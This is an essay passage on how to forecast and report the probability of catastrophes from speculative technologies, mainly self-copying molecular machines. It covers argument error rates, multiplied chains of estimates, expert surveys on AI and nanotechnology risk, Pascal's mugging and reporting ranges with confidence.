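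AI has gone much further in mathematics, where, as Binder notes, it has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without growing, heating or building anything, so p is close to 1 and faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results. These proofs are strong evidence about s, the speed and quality of the thinking, but almost no evidence about p in other fields.

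Google DeepMind's AlphaFold lies in between. Forethought points out that it has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, in some ways doing what would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured during the previous half-century. AI can make many experiments unnecessary where such an archive exists. Researchers have published a few hundred attempts at mechanosynthesis, on a handful of surfaces, so they would have to collect most of the data first.

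When a company credits a laboratory discovery to its AI, a forecaster should ask how much of the project the AI shortened. If people had already done most of the experiments, the AI may have shortened only the last few weeks of a project that took years. The discovery would be far better evidence of faster development if the AI chose the experiments and the time from first question to confirmed answer fell from years to weeks.

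### What to watch

The most direct measure of AI's effect on development time is calendar time per experiment, from the decision to run a test to a usable result. Laboratories seldom publish this, but they could easily record it, along with the number of rounds each project needed. The number of rounds should fall if AI is choosing better experiments. If it is only writing plans faster, the number of proposals will grow while the rounds and the time per round stay about the same.

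Automated laboratories would shorten each round, but longer operating hours alone have a limited effect. An instrument that runs day and night does about four times as much as one that runs 40 hours a week. Larger gains need more instruments or shorter tests. How long a laboratory can run unattended deserves more attention than how many samples it can process per hour, because a fault on the first night can waste the rest of the week.

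Humanoid robot output is a poor guide to machine-building capacity. It was doubling every six months up to 2025, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arm output is a better guide. Factories make about 570,000 arms a year, and output has been doubling roughly every eight years. If that doubling time fell towards one year, it would be hard to explain without a real change in industry. Denain and Rivière expect output of precision reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under present plans. Growth well beyond that would suggest that manufacturers are preparing for much larger numbers of robots.

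Factory construction times are the best check on the fastest estimates. If the number of factories doubled every week while each took six months to build, the number would grow about 67 million-fold in the time it took to build one, so builders would need about 67 million under construction for every one in operation. Weekly doubling would therefore require construction times to fall from months to weeks or days. The fastest construction so far has taken about six months.

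## Putting a probability on the scenario

A forecaster who has checked the physics and estimated the development time still has to turn those judgements into a probability. If a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's reasoning is right, so the forecaster also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues express this as

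P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In their example, the report's figure is one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

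The correction is large only for extreme claims. If the report had put the chance at 10 percent, the same doubts would have left it at about 10 percent. The formula also lowers estimates that catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who is 70 percent sure of an argument that catastrophe is 99 percent likely, and who would put the chance at 10 percent if the argument is wrong, should give an overall estimate of about 72 percent.

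### How often arguments fail

Retractions give a minimum for the error rate. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues consider their own figure of one in 1,000 rather optimistic. They add that the hard sciences may have a lower error rate than applied ones.

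Their division of errors into theory, model and calculation gives a way to estimate P(A) in parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct. Error rates are best documented for calculations. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In one case, a data-processing mistake turned protein molecules into their mirror images, and the researchers had to retract five prominent papers. The evidence on theories is only anecdotal. For example, biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. Nobody has an error rate for models, although most of the failed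 physical limits described earlier failed because their models were inadequate.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. One influential analysis of collider safety took about 30 steps to reach a risk bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. The experiment could still be safe even if the argument contained a mistake, so this figure is not the chance of disaster.

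P(X|¬A) is the hardest number to choose, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be for colliders. A reasonable starting point is the probability the forecaster would have given before reading the argument. Finding an error in a proof that a machine cannot work removes a reason to think the machine is impossible, but gives no new reason to think anyone will build it.

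### Applying the formula to an impossibility argument

If an impossibility argument is sound, the probability of the catastrophe is zero, so all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent confident in the argument and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it failed. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, which is too high to dismiss when the harm is human extinction.

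A second argument of equal strength would cut the risk by a factor of 20 if it were independent of the first. Both would fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, and the risk would fall to 0.025 percent, one in 4,000. If half of each argument's chance of failure came from a shared assumption, both would fail about 2.6 percent of the time and the risk would be 0.26 percent, so the second argument would cut the risk only by about half. Arguments from two chemists are not independent if both assume that a machine has to work in water. An argument from the energy supply and one from chemistry are closer to independent, though the same person may still have had a reason to want both to succeed.

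If the argument rests on a design limit, the 95 percent figure also needs an end date. A forecaster could be 99 percent confident that the limit will hold until 2030 but only 50 percent confident that it will hold until 2100.

### Multiplying the steps

Even if an impossibility argument fails, someone still has to build the device, it has to escape or be released, and it has to do enough harm. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might consider whether a self-copying molecular machine will cause human extinction by 2060.

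| Step | Sceptic | Advocate | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Someone builds it by 2060 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 | 45% |
| It is released | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 18% |
| The harm is severe enough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 27% |
| All four | 0.01% | about 4% | 405 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, which turn the multiplied ratios into a sum. The build date accounts for nearly half the gap. If the sceptic accepted the advocate's build date and changed nothing else, the sceptic's answer would rise from 0.01 to 0.15 percent. The first step, whether molecular machines are physically possible, accounts for the smallest share of the gap, although people have argued about it for decades. If the two forecasters agreed on 0.9 for that step, the sceptic's answer would rise only to 0.018 percent.

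An official who trusted both forecasters equally should use the average of their estimates, about 2 percent, which is half the advocate's figure and 200 times the sceptic's. To bring the official's estimate down to 0.1 percent, the sceptic has to show that the advocate is probably wrong, because even a sceptic's estimate of zero would leave the average at about 2 percent.

Each probability in the chain has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose both forecasters give the machine a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060 if AI makes research much faster, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The sceptic's 0.02 then implies a 2 percent chance of fast AI research, and the advocate's 0.3 implies 59 percent. So even for the sceptic, about half of the futures in which someone builds the machine are futures with fast AI research. If the chance of release is, say, 50 percent with fast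 AI research and 9 percent without it, the sceptic's average is about 0.1 over all futures but about 0.3 over those in which the machine is built. Using the first average would understate the sceptic's final answer by a factor of three.

Splitting the build date like this also shows which evidence would narrow the gap. The two forecasters agree about the machine but disagree about the speed of AI research, so more evidence about the chemistry would not bring their forecasts closer. Suppose they also agree that the probability of laboratories finishing typical projects five times as fast by 2032 is 0.8 if fast AI research is coming and 0.1 if it is not. If laboratories do speed up that much, Bayes' rule moves the forecasters' build probabilities to about 8 and 46 percent, a ratio of 6 instead of 15. If they don't, the probabilities move to about 1.2 and 13 percent, a ratio of 11. For forecasters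 who disagreed about the machine itself, a better test would be whether anyone can carry out the first step not yet achieved, which for molecular machines is making a stiff three-dimensional part.

Chains of this kind can look more objective than they are. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards. Two of the sources used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Another author, who estimated the risk of nuclear war from a chain of four events, openly chose evidence that would keep him from seeming alarmist.

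Beard and colleagues also warn against multiplying the ends of ranges, because several estimates are unlikely to all be too high at once. If each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of three either way, multiplying the extremes gives a factor of 81, but a factor of about nine is more accurate if the errors are independent. For complicated scenarios they favour Bayesian networks, diagrams in which every event has a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes. These handle dependence between steps much better than a simple chain, but someone still has to estimate every probability in the tables.

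### Routes nobody has listed

The chain covers a single route to catastrophe, but a forecast of extinction from any cause must include every route. The forecaster can add the probabilities of the listed routes, subtract any overlap, and then add a term for unlisted routes. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk of extinction, so this term could be larger than the others combined. It is also the easiest to abuse, because no calculation can refute a route that nobody has described.

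It helps to set the term for unlisted routes before adding up the total, and to leave it unchanged when a listed route is ruled out. Suppose the listed routes add up to 1 percent and the forecaster allows 0.5 percent for the rest. If new evidence rules out a listed route worth 0.4 percent, the total should fall from 1.5 to 1.1 percent. A forecaster who still says 1.5 percent has moved the lost probability into the unlisted term, and if they do this every time, no evidence can lower the forecast. If P(X|¬A) already includes designs that a sceptic overlooked, the unlisted term should leave them out, so that the same ignorance isn't counted twice.

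A method from ecology can roughly estimate how many routes are missing. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in a second catch already have marks. Similarly, two teams could list routes without consulting each other. If one lists 12, the other lists 10 and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 of those, which suggests that one is missing. Teams that have read the same books will miss the same routes, so the true number is probably higher, and the estimate doesn't measure how likely the missing route is. But if the two lists hardly overlapped, a small term for unlisted routes would be very hard to defend.

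### What experts have said

Forecasters can also ask experts for the final probability directly. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the answers of people at a July 2008 conference on such risks in Oxford. These are some of the median estimates for events before 2100.

| Cause | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
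| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | 19% |

Respondents gave molecular weapons and superintelligent AI the same median probability of causing extinction. For AI, the median was also the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone. For molecular weapons, the median for extinction was half the median for a billion deaths.

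The 5 percent estimate for molecular weapons killing everyone looks high given the record of past forecasts, which supported a starting range of about 5 to 40 percent for an imagined technology being developed at all. For the estimate to hold, the weapons, once developed, would need a one in eight chance of killing everyone if the chance of development is 40 percent, and would have to be certain to kill everyone if it is 5 percent.

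Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several biases. Respondents also proposed risks the survey had not listed, including a totalitarian world government and bad crisis management.

Molecular weapons have since nearly vanished from such discussions. *Extinction of the human species*, published in 2025, has one sentence on molecular manufacturing and gives no probability for it. It also reports the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI that does not share human aims. Critics consider his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high, and Ord claims only that his estimates are the right order of magnitude. One in six is close to the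 19 percent of 2008, but the two figures are not independent, because Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. They also cover different outcomes, since an existential catastrophe can leave people alive.

Larger groups have disagreed just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. Since 2023 people in AI have also shared personal estimates called P(doom), often without a date or a definition of doom, so two people who quote different numbers may not disagree.

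All these survey answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Experts have since been found to underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but the surveys don't show how much anyone's extinction estimate depended on when they expected it to arrive.

In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz uses the term "guru fallacy" for treating an expert's guess as a probability without evidence that the expert can judge that particular question. There is no such evidence for extinction, since nobody has a record of forecasting it. Superforecasters come closest, but their advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than a year ahead, as Beard and colleagues note. Prediction markets don't solve the problem either, because a bet on extinction cannot pay out.

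Combining opinions creates further problems. People who fill in a survey at a conference have often just heard one another's views. Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts give superintelligence a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of arriving, and a 1, 50 and 90 percent chance of causing extinction if it does. Multiplying the two medians gives 25 percent, but multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.9, 25 and 9 percent, which have a median of 9 percent.

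Asking experts for their reasoning can make their estimates more useful. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and what such a disease would have to be like. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. Other people can test that claim more easily than a bare estimate of zero, so the steps in an expert's reasoning are worth more than the final number.

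### When no number is defensible

Sometimes a forecaster can't defend even a wide range of probabilities. Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, used nanotechnology as his example because nobody knew whether the feared devices were feasible or what they would look like. Both sides of the debate relied on what he calls mere possibility arguments. One side opposed developing nanotechnology because it could lead to mind control, and the other supported it because it could clear blocked arteries. Each side noticed how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own.

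Mere possibility arguments can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is sensible to warn him that it might be loaded, even with no reason to think it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit; for example, almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Hansson proposes two tests to sort them. The test of alternative effects is whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of equal importance. Insect-sized flying robots might make attacks easier, but they might also prevent wars by giving governments better intelligence about one another. Hansson leaves open which argument is stronger. The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful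 invention, so this is not a particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

RAND's geoengineering scenario does poorly on the second test because people could manufacture the gases without AI. The scenario is therefore a weak argument against AI until someone names a step that AI makes easier, though it still supports monitoring who produces the gases.

Hansson's tests remove bad arguments but don't rank the ones that remain. *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011) goes a little further, with a five-step procedure that includes a scientific check of each argument and treats a danger as more serious if it is novel or has no limit in space and time. A replicator that could spread outdoors meets both conditions, whereas a factory that could explode meets neither.

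Betz works on how to report possibilities without probabilities. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) separates verified possibilities, which have been shown to be consistent with present knowledge, from falsified ones, which have been shown to be inconsistent with it. Many scenarios have been neither verified nor falsified.

| Standing | Example |
|---|---|
| Shown to be possible | Placing carbon at a chosen site by mechanical force, on silicon at 4 kelvin |
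| Neither shown nor ruled out | A stiff machine that copies itself outdoors |
| Ruled out | A machine that copies itself without a source of energy |

People tend to drop the middle row. In 2001 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, based its range for future sea level rise only on model simulations, although the models left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Betz says the panel thereby treated what nobody had shown to be possible as if it were impossible. The IPCC's later reports added upper bounds. Betz finds a related fault in arguments that refute every known version of a danger and conclude that the danger is impossible, since there may be a version nobody has thought of.

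A range is also of little use if readers pick the part they like. In 2015 auditors estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded from the report that this was enough.

One way to decide what to do about the middle row is to calculate the probability at which a precaution would pay for itself, and ask only whether the true probability is higher or lower. Suppose a precaution costs 100 million dollars and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is worth a million dollars, the precaution pays for itself at any risk above about one in eight million. Few people could confidently say that the risk from an open scenario is lower than that, so nearly every precaution against extinction seems to pass this test.

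### Whether tiny probabilities forbid everything

That result looks absurd because a sufficiently frightening story would then justify stopping almost any activity. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can always raise the reward enough to outweigh his doubt.

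In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial flying, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He admits that the mugging objection is reasonable in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. In other cases, he says, people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern.

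The reply about AI is fair within limits, since 3 percent, or even 0.38 percent, is far higher than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's mugging will keep his promise. But it depends on the same expert guesses that Betz distrusts. It also doesn't help with devices that have hardly any experts, because the people most worried about an obscure technology are often the only ones who have studied it.

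Ord and colleagues give a better answer for those cases. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. The two tiny risks cancel. This reasoning is close to Hansson's test of alternative effects. A small probability therefore deserves attention only if there is some reason to think that acting makes the disaster more likely than not acting, a condition that cosmic rays and colliders met in 1999.

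Pascal's mugging also requires stakes that can grow without limit, for instance by counting enormous numbers of future people. With only eight billion lives at stake, a probability of one in 10¹⁵ amounts to eight millionths of an expected death, which is small enough to ignore. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by reporting the probability and the number of people now alive who would die, and stating the value of future generations as a separate assumption.

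Very small probabilities can be meaningful when people know exactly how a process works, as with lottery odds of one in many millions. Nobody has that knowledge about a speculative technology, so a figure such as one in 10¹⁵ usually leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. "Probably below one in 100,000, with no known mechanism" would be a more accurate estimate.

A risk can also deserve attention without justifying a ban. A one in a million chance of extinction easily justifies an afternoon's calculation, but banning a whole field of research calls for a much stronger case because it gives up the field's benefits, some of which may also save lives. Price's own example supports a modest response. The engineers who feared for the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 wanted NASA to delay a launch in freezing weather, not to give up spaceflight.

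### How to report the forecast

A single percentage leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to check it. The IPCC states separately how likely something is and how confident it is in the finding, and Beard and colleagues recommend this practice. Unlike "2 percent", "between 0.01 and 4 percent, with low confidence" shows the reader that next year's figure may be very different.

The report should also name the weakest step, meaning the one whose uncertainty adds most to the width of the range. This may not be the least likely step. A joint report for the two invented forecasters could take this form.

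| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and date | A self-copying molecular machine causes human extinction by the end of 2060 |
| Range | 0.01 to 4 percent, with an average of 2 percent |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has built a stiff part, let alone a machine |
| Left out | All other routes to extinction, listed or not |
| Weakest step | Someone builds it by 2060 (2 to 30 percent) |
| Would raise it | Laboratories finish typical projects five times as fast by 2032: new range 0.04 to 6 percent |
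| Would lower it | They do not: new range 0.006 to 1.7 percent |

The last two rows are the most valuable because the forecasters have to write them in advance. If 2032 comes without faster laboratories and the advocate still says 4 percent, readers can ask what other evidence kept the estimate from falling.
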